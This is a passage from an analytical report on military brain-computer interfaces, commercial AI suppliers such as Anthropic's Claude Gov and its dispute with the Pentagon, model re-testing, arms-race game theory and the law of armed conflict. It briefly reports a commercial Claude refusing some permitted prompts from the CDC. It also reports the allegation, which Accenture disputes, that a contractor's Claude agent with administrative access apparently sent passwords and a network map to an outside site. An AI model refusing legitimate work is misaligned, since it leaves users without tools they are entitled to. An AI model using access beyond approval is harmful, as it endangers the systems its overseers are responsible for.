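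Two features of the test explain much of the difference. First, DARPA counted 2,304 "target events" an hour. If these were all real targets, one appeared every 1.6 seconds, which is more often than on almost any sentry's shift. Second, according to the news report *Darpa brainwave threat detection*, the operator saw about ten images a second, and the system then showed again those that had triggered a P300 so that the operator could consider them properly. The imaginary device above, which wrongly flags 5%, would have cut 810 false alarms to about 40. Conscious judgement may have removed many of the rest, but the published totals do not separate the two steps, so they don't show what a gun would have hit if it had fired at every P300.

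Even the imaginary device would be useful as a filter. An analyst viewing ten images a second would get through the 10,000 images in 17 minutes, and could then spend two seconds on each of the 585 alarms, which would take another 20 minutes. Examining all 10,000 images for two seconds each would take more than five and a half hours.

In newer trials, Li and colleagues report, existing decoders performed significantly worse when people looked for a new kind of target, such as cars instead of planes, and the software had not been recalibrated. Their improved decoder also analyses the image and compares it with a description of the target. This is sensible engineering, but in a weapon it would mean that an alarm attributed to the soldier came partly from image-recognition software.

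Distinguishing armed people from unarmed people is harder than detecting people. In a 2017 US Army study, participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare those without them. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up, according to a footnote in Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*.

### Koecke's case against reactive weapons

In her article, Koecke asks whether a soldier may lawfully fire a weapon through a brain-computer interface (BCI). She compares two ways of controlling an unmanned ground vehicle armed with a machine gun. In Mode A, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. In Mode B, the soldier watches rapid images of the vehicle's surroundings, and the gun fires as soon as the BCI detects the brain's response to a target. This happens 250 to 500 milliseconds after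 the image appears, before the soldier is aware of having recognised anything.

Koecke first has to show that a legal review under Article 36 can cover a soldier. She argues that the soldier does not become a weapon, because he or she can still switch the brain-computer interface (BCI) off. But the soldier does become part of a weapon system, because the BCI gun cannot fire without its operator's brain, whereas an enemy who captures an ordinary rifle can fire it. The soldier is therefore both a combatant and a component of the system, so the legal review has to cover the soldier, the BCI and the gun together.

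Mode A passes because its operator can hesitate and look again like any other soldier. Koecke illustrates the problem with Mode B using an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon, and he turns out to have shot a wolf that had taken one of his goats. The Mode B gun might have killed him before anyone found this out. The operator also has too little time to weigh civilian harm properly. The legal scholar Gregor Noll concludes that nobody can judge proportionality subconsciously, because doing so requires reasoning in language. Koecke does not go quite so far, since soldiers under fire do not reason in sentences either. She objects that the Mode B soldier cannot guide, predict or veto the result.

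Koecke does not accept testing as sufficient assurance for Mode B, because IHL requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation, and letting the same person decide consciously is an obvious precaution. In such a test, soldiers would identify targets subconsciously in a simulation, then review the same scenes at leisure. If the two judgements nearly always matched, the army would know how the weapon behaves. Some scholars accept this kind of assurance for autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon might outperform a human, but Koecke thinks Mode B can at best equal Mode A.

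She also does not accept speed as an excuse. A ban would slow both sides equally, and a force that speeds up the fighting by choosing Mode B cannot cite that speed as its reason for needing Mode B.

Koecke applies a standard of meaningful human control drawn from Jonathan Kwik's work, which requires operators to understand the situation and the system, be able to choose when to use it, and be able to adjust, supervise and abort it during use. The Mode B soldier can do nearly all of this, including limiting how many targets the gun may engage, but cannot veto a particular shot because the signal that fires the gun comes before awareness. Koecke concludes that reactive BCIs lack meaningful human control, violate distinction and proportionality, and are unlawful from the outset.

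### Can there be control without a deliberate command?

Koecke is right about the gun she describes, but her argument depends on when the gun fires, not on the kind of brain signal that triggers it. If the gun waited two seconds after each P300 and showed the soldier the image again, as DARPA's system did, the signal would still be subconscious, but the soldier could veto the shot. However, the delay would remove most of the speed that made Mode B attractive, and two seconds may be too short for anything better than the hurried approval that Bode warns about.

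The soldier's intentions also affect a reactive signal more than the word "subconscious" suggests. In *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification* (2025), researchers told participants which of five kinds of infrared image to look for, with the other four as background. The same image could therefore be a target in one round and not in the next, so the brain's response depends on an instruction that the person has understood and accepted. This goes some way towards meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons. It probably does not go far enough, because the response may track "man with a rifle" without registering the dead wolf beside him. Their theory therefore supports much the same conclusion about Mode B as Koecke's, without relying on the veto.

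A reactive BCI can increase human control if it is used to stop a weapon from firing. Gielas describes experiments that correct a robot using the error-related potential, the brain's rapid response to seeing a machine make a mistake. An autonomous gun could hold its fire whenever its supervisor's brain produced this response. The supervisor would gain influence over the gun without giving a deliberate command, so the lack of such a command does not by itself mean a lack of control. Errors would also do less harm. With the accuracy of the imaginary device, the system would stop 90% of wrong shots and only 5% of right ones. Gielas calls the research early-stage, and no army should rely on such a system yet.

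Koecke's reply about speed is weaker than the rest of her case, because a ban slows both sides only if both obey it. A force that gave up Mode B might also turn to a fully autonomous gun, which could be just as fast without involving a soldier's brain.

She also concedes that real devices increasingly mix active and reactive signals, so the two modes are simplifications, and that some lawyers would apply the duty of precaution only to particular attacks. On their view, an army could lawfully buy Mode B but would then have to be careful where it used it. Guy Eden, another legal scholar she cites, likens the reactive operator's brain to a processing machine but denies that the operator becomes a mere object. These points leave open whether a court could find criminal intent behind a shot that nobody decided to fire.

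### Interference, fatigue and altered judgement

An enemy might attack the device instead of the soldier. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that researchers have shown network-connected BCIs to be vulnerable to attackers, who could steal brain data, insert false signals or disable the device. False signals could cause movements the user never intended. Jamming alone could cut the soldier off from a drone, and NeuroDoctrine's headband sent its commands over an ordinary Bluetooth link. The primer avoids the phrase "brain hacking" because people use it for too many different things, and it points out that the intruder in a cyberattack gets into a connected device, not a brain. This correction is useful for a headset that only reads signals, but it is less reassuring for a device that stimulates the brain, because a false signal could then affect the brain directly.

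Such an attack would also make it hard to establish what happened. If a drone fired without apparent reason, investigators would have to work out whether the soldier meant it to, the decoder misread the soldier, or an enemy inserted the command. Gielas suggests that passive BCIs could help by recording stress and mental workload at the time. These records might show that a soldier was exhausted, but not what the soldier intended.

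A tired operator who has stopped looking carefully may not produce the response that a reactive BCI needs. Gielas suggests that passive BCIs could help by detecting that one soldier is overloaded and passing a decision to another who is coping better. This could make lawful decisions more likely. Enemark cites a report that the planned Tempest fighter would have sensors in the pilot's helmet, so that AI could take over if the pilot became overwhelmed or lost consciousness.

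False alarms could also take control away from a fit pilot. If the helmet checks the pilot once a minute and wrongly detects a crisis 5% of the time, it would raise about six false alarms on a two-hour flight. If each one handed the aircraft to the AI, the pilot would lose control six times. Engineers would presumably require several alarms in a row before a takeover, which would make false takeovers rarer but delay help for a pilot who really has passed out.

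A different worry is that stimulation may impair the judgement a soldier would need to notice its effects. Drugs are the nearest precedent. Enemark reports that the US Air Force stopped authorising amphetamines after concerns about impaired judgement and addiction, and switched to the alertness drug modafinil. He also cites the ethicist Jessica Wolfendale, who argues that some performance-enhancing drugs might produce dissociation, a state in which soldiers are not fully aware of what they are doing and may commit atrocities.

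It is unclear how far this applies to electrical or magnetic stimulation. Mantellassi and Madziwa call for more study of neurotechnology's long-term psychological and physical effects on soldiers, and of soldiers' return to an unenhanced state. They also mention the possibility of commanders using implants to influence soldiers' emotions and behaviour remotely, but class it among the more speculative applications.

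### Whether a soldier can refuse

Mantellassi and Madziwa see soldiers' informed consent and their right and ability to refuse enhancement as critical issues. Enemark notes that military personnel in an experiment may not be free to give or withdraw consent. A soldier may find it hard to refuse, for example, if the officer asking for volunteers also decides who gets promoted.

A soldier can take off a headset but cannot take out an implant. Even wearable sensors may be hard to refuse when they are built into equipment the soldier needs, such as a pilot's helmet. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that some scientists fear AI will be able to monitor soldiers' mental states before there are safeguards against misuse of the data.

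Koecke's legal argument depends partly on the soldier's freedom to stop using the BCI at any time. In her account, this freedom is why the soldier remains a person using a weapon. But the soldier has little of this freedom in practice if an officer has ordered them to keep the headset on, or if taking it off would leave the unit undefended.

### Enhancement as a way to keep up with AI

Some researchers see BCIs as a way to keep humans in control. In a RAND study quoted by Enemark, Anika Binnendijk and colleagues predicted that BCIs could become "the only way" for people to stay effectively engaged in wartime decisions and keep pace with machines. DARPA gave a similar reason for N3. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno and colleagues, 2022) quotes a programme official who expected conflicts on timelines "too short for humans to effectively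 manage" with current technology.

Enemark examines the idea through "Loyal Wingmen", armed drones that would fly beside a crewed fighter jet. The pilot might supervise up to five of them, give them standing instructions and take over when necessary. If a drone's AI produced a list of targets faster than the pilot could check it, the pilot might miss a civilian aircraft on the list. A brain-computer interface (BCI) could let the pilot override the drone without moving a hand.

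How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. In the earlier example of a drone about to hit the wrong vehicle, the operator's order came 3 seconds too late. If a BCI saved half a second of hand movement, the order would still arrive 2.5 seconds late. A faster link saved the vehicle without a BCI. Enemark himself points out that a pilot flying near the drones avoids the few seconds that a satellite link adds. A BCI that only sends commands also does little for an operator who is slow to notice or decide.

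A two-way BCI might help more, because it could put the drone's data directly into the pilot's brain. Enemark worries most about this version because, without a screen or voice in between, pilots might feel so much at one with the AI that the idea of overriding it no longer made sense to them. Mantellassi and Madziwa likewise warn that operators might be unable to tell the machine's inputs from their own thoughts. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, whom Enemark cites, compare such a soldier to a minotaur, a human body directed by a non-human head.

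Nobody has tested this, since no such weapon exists, and the merging of minds is conjecture. But in the experiments on automation bias, people followed bad advice even from a machine they could see was separate from them. They probably wouldn't be more critical of advice that felt like their own idea.

Enemark's other objection is that implants could endanger captured pilots. Prisoners of war are normally protected because they can no longer fight. If a pilot's implant could summon an armed drone, captors might kill the pilot or force surgery to remove the device. They might even harm pilots who had no implant but were suspected of having one. The danger applies only to implants, and only within range of a working link. A force could design implants to switch off on capture, but captors would have little reason to believe it had done so.

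Armed forces could also slow the machines down so that people can keep pace. Enemark doubts that they would accept this, because they want to outpace their enemies. But a modest version, giving each pilot fewer drones, seems practical. If each drone needs a decision every 30 seconds, a pilot with five drones has 6 seconds for each decision, and a pilot with two has 15. Enemark concludes that armed forces should keep requiring drones that people can control without altering their brains. That is sound advice, at least until someone shows that a two-way BCI leaves its user able to disagree.

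### Influencing how other people think

Armed forces also try to change how enemy soldiers or whole populations think, which many writers call cognitive warfare. Mantellassi and Madziwa expect consumer neurotechnology to make such campaigns more precise. Headbands and similar products collect data that others can use to infer the wearer's mental state. A government that obtained this data could tailor its messages to each wearer, much as advertisers already do with browsing habits. Their primer presents this as a risk and does not measure how well it would work.

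Devices that act directly on an enemy's brain are more speculative. Gielas cites Jean-Marc Rickli and Marcello Ienca, who suggest that BCIs could in principle disrupt an adversary's thinking, senses or movement. She also warns that brain stimulation could be used for torture. Today's BCIs must be worn on the head or implanted, so prisoners would be the most likely victims.

The effects of an influence campaign are hard to measure. Suppose one lowers support for a war from 50% to 49.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by comparing two random surveys, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, an analyst would need roughly

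16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005² = 160,000 people in each survey

Even surveys of that size would show only that opinion had changed, not why. A lost battle or a rise in the price of bread could also have changed it, and people in a country at war may not tell a stranger what they think of the war.

The effects are also hard to confine. A false story meant for enemy soldiers can reach their children, neutral countries and the voters of the state that invented it. People may keep repeating it for years after the state has deleted the original, and a stop order has no effect on anyone who already believes it. The state could publish a correction, but it would have to admit that it invented the story.

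## How suppliers, testing and rivalry leave armed forces behind

Armed forces used to specify most of their equipment in detail and then keep it for decades. But the most capable AI models come from commercial firms, which train them mainly for civilian customers and replace them within months. A force that buys one has to accept what the supplier built, test it again whenever it changes and find staff who understand it. If the force also fears falling behind a rival, it starts to see these tasks as delays.

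### What buyers cannot see or keep

A language model is a set of billions of numbers adjusted by training. Nobody can tell from those numbers how it will answer a particular question, so the supplier finds out mostly by asking it thousands of questions. A buyer can do the same, but usually doesn't know what material the model was trained on or which answers the supplier rewarded. A weakness that comes from those choices may stay hidden until an officer asks a question that exposes it.

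The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a harmless example from 2025. The commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Nothing suggests that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Similar unexpected refusals in a military headquarters during an attack could deprive staff of a tool they had planned to use, and only the supplier could retrain it.

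Suppliers can also interrupt a service. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut over parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, and that troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Other European forces have become similarly dependent on a supplier, because NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven in 2025.

Russia depends on Nvidia for the minicomputers in its Molniya drones, but they work without any connection to the company, so Nvidia cannot monitor them or switch them off. Russia therefore has more control over these computers in use than Ukraine has over Starlink, though it may struggle to buy more of them.

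### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, used a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

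In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

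Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic based its limits on these uses on its knowledge of how its models fail, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

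According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by WFMD, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal.

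On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. The war against Iran began the next day, when Claude was still part of Maven. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, a day before Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

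### Where the case stands

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She saw no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

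The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the other designation and in April refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. In the majority's view, the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the grounds that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not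 the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out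 of contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

The courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Judge Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Washington majority was concerned with what Anthropic builds into a model before delivery. Both can be right, because a supplier of this kind cannot control a model already in use but has a great deal of influence over the next one. Michael, arguing the Pentagon's case, warned in mid-March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. Any other supplier of a closed model would pose that risk too.

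### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument concerns predictability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Having to call the company would also slow an officer's decision in the unusual cases where time is shortest. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

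Anthropic's case is also about predictability. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets by itself, the restriction prevents the Pentagon from using it where the control gap would be widest. A commander might prefer to learn about that unreliability from the company that trained the model, before a strike goes wrong. Allowing "any lawful use" does little to address this problem, because a use can be lawful in general and still be beyond a particular model's abilities.

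The spokesman's statement suggests that the two sides wanted similar things in early 2026 but disagreed over who could change the rules later. The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's main internal rule, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent case. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each attack, and it does not cover cyber capabilities. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress because it is a policy and not a statute, whereas a contract with Anthropic would have been harder to change.

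Suppliers have little reason to insist on such a contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. Any other firm that doubts its model is ready for war now knows it could lose money by saying so.

### What lapses when a model changes

Claude Gov shows what happens to a force's assurances about a model after approval. Anthropic first went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a security clearance. The model then went through security tests and independent evaluations, in which cloud providers and the Pentagon gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Staff then started using it and, over the following months, presumably learned where it tended to go wrong.

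An Anthropic executive's evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says that Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software. When Anthropic trains a better model, it replaces the old one completely, and evaluators have to test it before it goes into service. The government relied on the same description of the tests. Each replacement therefore renews some assurances, while others lapse without anyone deciding that they should.

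| Assurance | After a new model arrives |
|---|---|
| Clearance of the supplier | Still valid, unless the supplier changes too |
| Security tests and evaluation of the model | Lapse, but evaluators repeat them before approval |
| Accuracy of staff and software working together | Lapses, and a test of the model alone does not restore it |
| Staff's knowledge of typical mistakes | Partly out of date, and may mislead |
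| Advice and instructions written around the old error rates | Out of date until someone rewrites them |

A more accurate model can still make mistakes its users don't expect. Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets only 30 wrong. An overall score would show only the improvement. But if the new model has fixed 40 of the old mistakes, 10 remain and 20 are new. Reviewers who have learned to look for the original 50 won't be looking for the new ones, which make up two-thirds of the errors.

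After a change to an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to repeat earlier tests to check that safety features still work, and to test any new behaviour. It does not require the same for a language model that summarises reports for targeting staff, because that model is not a weapon.

The dispute with Anthropic led to a much larger change. Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither remark is about accuracy, and users may prefer a model because they found it more reliable or only because they found it more agreeable.

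Michael also said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He is right, because a force with several suppliers can drop one during a war. But it also has more testing to do. If three suppliers each release a model every two months, there are 18 models to test each year. At three weeks per evaluation, that is 54 weeks of work, more than one team can do in a year. The force could skip some versions, but Hegseth's strategy asks for the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

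### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who do this kind of checking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 to 46. The office, which reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work under realistic conditions, also lost its contractor support. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year and considered much of the office's work redundant.

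The office mostly oversees tests that the armed services run, so halving its staff does not halve the testing. The services may get weapons into use faster. But each service judges equipment it has chosen and wants to buy, and fewer outsiders will be there to question a trial that leaves out snow, jamming or crowded streets. The office also loses people who know how to test AI, just as the department is buying much more of it.

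In early 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a unit of about 30 people that Congress had written into law. It taught commands how to avoid harming civilians and how to learn from cases where they had. By the time of the Minab strike, Centcom's civilian-harm team was down to one person. A full team would at least have been responsible for asking who was in the building.

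The skill shortages predate these cuts. In June 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In December 2023 it found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so it could not properly plan how many specialists it needed. The department may have improved since, but these findings still help explain how it came to depend so heavily on one company's model. A buyer without its own specialists has to rely on the seller for advice about what to test.

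Using AI more does not necessarily teach people to check it. One official told Vincent that every product brought to him must have been through AI at least once, partly to force his team to learn. The team will probably learn to use AI, but in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than they should have. When everyone in an office must use the software, it is also hard to argue that it is wrong.

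### Rivalry as a game

Governments often justify haste by pointing to a rival. Hegseth's strategy does so openly, telling the department that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, where models do not quite do what people intend. The reasoning is easiest to follow as a game in which two states each decide whether to keep slow human checks on their weapons or drop them. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the first state, and the game is the same from the rival's side.

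| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep checks | 4 | 0 |
| Drop checks | 3 | 2 |

Both states like it best when both keep their checks. But a state that keeps them alone does worst, because its opponent fires first. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its checks, keeping them is worth 4*p* on average. Dropping them is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Keeping the checks is therefore better only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3. A state that is 60% sure that its rival will keep its checks will drop its own, even though it would prefer both sides to keep them. The rival can reason the same way, and both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

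In this version the two states mainly need to trust each other. If being the only fast side were worth 5 instead of 3, each state would do better by dropping its checks whatever the other did, so trust would not be enough. That version is the prisoner's dilemma. Which version fits depends on how decisive a few seconds are, and people who invoke an arms race seldom address this.

The calculation changes when weapons are unreliable. Suppose a state that drops the checks loses 1 point through strikes on its own troops, wasted missiles and angry allies. It then needs to be just over one-third sure of its rival's restraint to keep the checks. If the loss is more than 2 points, it should keep them whatever the rival does. The US Army's largely automatic Patriot batteries caused this kind of loss in 2003, when they killed three friendly airmen although enemy aircraft were hardly a threat.

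The game also covers only checks that take time during the fighting, and many of the most useful checks don't. If the Pentagon had in peacetime connected the separate databases behind the Minab error, doing so would not have delayed any missiles in 2026.

Rivalry does not explain every rush either. US leaders hurried the first strikes on Iran because they wanted an overwhelming assault, not because Iran was about to overtake them with faster targeting software. An army facing a much weaker enemy usually has time to spend another hour on each target, but may skip it because someone senior has asked for more targets.

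Ukraine and Russia fit the argument much better. Jamming pushes both towards drones that need no pilot, and neither has any reason to expect restraint from the other. Ukraine also has the strongest case for skipping long trials, because soldiers may die while engineers wait for results. It does much of the testing of its recognition software in combat, which produces a great deal of evidence about whether drones hit tanks but much less about the people they hit by mistake.

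### Are armed forces reckless or cautious?

There is plenty of evidence that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or an inbox, or build agents with it. In July, the platform's task force taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access may vary. Some of these restrictions are probably ordinary bureaucracy, but they still limit what a faulty model can do.

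China's armed forces also have doubts about AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found that defence experts were worried about shortcomings in data, networks and testing. Such articles may partly be bids for funding, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that China is about to hand its weapons over to machines. In November 2024 the Chinese and American presidents also agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests each thought the other might prefer restraint, at least where a mistake would be worst.

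Commanders are held responsible for accidents, so they are wary of new weapons, as the US Navy was after its drone boats crashed. They are less reliably cautious once a system is familiar. It took 18 months to clear Anthropic for classified work, but Maven's users could then plan strikes in minutes. A purchase must pass legal, budget and security reviews, but nobody has to approve a gradual change in how much staff trust the system.

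Slow official systems can also tempt people to use other tools. In October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, which relays the investigation, the agent had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the contractor's motive is unknown. If the report is right, no evaluator had approved the agent for that system, and the Pentagon's careful tests of Claude Gov would not have protected against it.

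## How loss of control affects compliance with the rules on attacks

The main treaty rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker needs some control over a weapon to follow them, although they do not make control a separate requirement. How much control is needed depends on the rule.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, by the law professor Jensen (2020), describes the protocol's detailed precautions as customary law, which binds every state. Most lawyers also consider distinction and proportionality to be customary law.

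### Distinction and weapons nobody can aim

Under Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must "direct their operations only against military objectives". Article 51(4) therefore bans indiscriminate attacks. A commander with perfect control of a weapon can break this rule by firing without aiming at a specific military objective. But the article also bans attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", or whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". To comply with those two bans, an attacker must be able to aim the weapon and limit its effects.

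The words "as required by this Protocol" matter for self-spreading code because the protocol allows some incidental harm to civilians. Code does not become unlawful merely by spreading beyond its intended network. The effects that count in law are death, injury and damage to civilian objects. Stuxnet spread widely but is known to have sabotaged only its target, so these effects stayed limited. NotPetya had no check that would have spared civilian computers. If an army released a worm on the open internet that wiped every machine it reached, the attack would be very hard to justify legally. The same worm might be lawful on an isolated military network, where it could not reach civilian systems.

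The treaty gives no error rate above which an unpredictable weapon becomes indiscriminate, and the kind of error seems to matter at least as much as the rate. Gunners know how their shells scatter, so they can keep a margin between the target and the nearest village. A drone that attacks the wrong object once in 50 uses may miss less often than a gun, but if nobody knows what it will mistake for a tank, nobody can choose a safe margin. In November 2026 the ICRC urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons by treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

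If a single malfunction, such as a jammed fin, makes a missile hit a house, the attacker still aimed at a military objective with a weapon that could be aimed. But the legal position changes once the attacker knows about the fault. The weapon in the earlier example fails half the time in snow, and its first failure in winter might be an accident. An army that has counted twenty such failures and launches it again in a snowstorm is using a weapon that it cannot aim in those conditions.

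Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and attackers who doubt whether a school or a house is in military use must presume that it is not. The minimum score in a target profile is not a probability of being right, so it does not fix how much doubt is acceptable. A wrong record can be worse than a low score, because reviewers may not doubt it. At Minab, the old military label left reviewers in no doubt, so the presumption did not apply.

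### Proportionality when the weapon picks the target

Article 51(5) treats an attack as indiscriminate if it "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that is excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker expected beforehand, not what happened, so someone has to be able to foresee the harm and weigh it against the advantage before the attack.

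An attacker cannot avoid the test by remaining ignorant. In her report on an expert panel in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), US Army lawyer Emily Bobenrieth says states must make a good-faith effort to foresee harm to civilians. If software helps estimate that harm, the people deciding need good grounds to trust it, including safeguards against an enemy tampering with its training data.

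An autonomous weapon makes both sides of the proportionality comparison uncertain. Its operator may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, as Anews points out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). It might find a command vehicle on an empty track, or a supply truck outside a clinic. One solution is to assess the worst case the settings allow, which is the least valuable target in the most crowded place. If that attack would be proportionate, so would the others. If not, the commander can shrink the area, shorten the search or narrow the target profile. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, recommends limits on time, area and payload partly because they help show that people judged proportionality. A commander may resist such limits because they also make the weapon less useful.

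A wide search area can also cause problems under another part of the same article, which forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. If an officer makes one judgement for a whole town and a drone then carries out six missile attacks there, lawyers could argue about whether six precise strikes are a bombardment. But making one judgement for all of them is close to what the rule was written to prevent.

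The answer can also depend on who makes the judgement. Suppose that on each mission a drone has a 0.5% chance of hitting a bus carrying 40 people, and a force plans 200 missions.

expected deaths per mission = 0.005 × 40 = 0.2

expected deaths over 200 missions = 200 × 0.2 = 40

The officer who launches the ninetieth drone may reasonably think it is unlikely to hit a bus, but the headquarters that approves the whole campaign should expect about one such hit. The treaty's wording refers to attacks, not campaigns, which favours the officer's view that each mission looks harmless. It is also unclear whether hitting the wrong vehicle counts as "incidental" harm, since the word usually describes harm to people near a lawful target.

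Jensen argues that the judge need not be human, because the law prescribes an analysis but not who must perform it. He cites the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the usual standard, that of a reasonable military commander, as a product of history that could be adapted to machines. The ICRC disagrees, holding that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make these judgements in context.

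It is also hard in practice to teach a weapon to judge proportionality. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who observes that software learns from precise labels, while the law's terms are vague, perhaps by design. To teach a program what "excessive" means, engineers would need a large set of past attacks marked as proportionate or not, and lawyers would disagree about many of them. Jensen answers that a weapon that cannot apply the rule may not be used. This condition is stricter than it sounds, because nobody yet knows how to test whether a weapon can judge proportionality for itself.

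### Precautions and attacks nobody can call off

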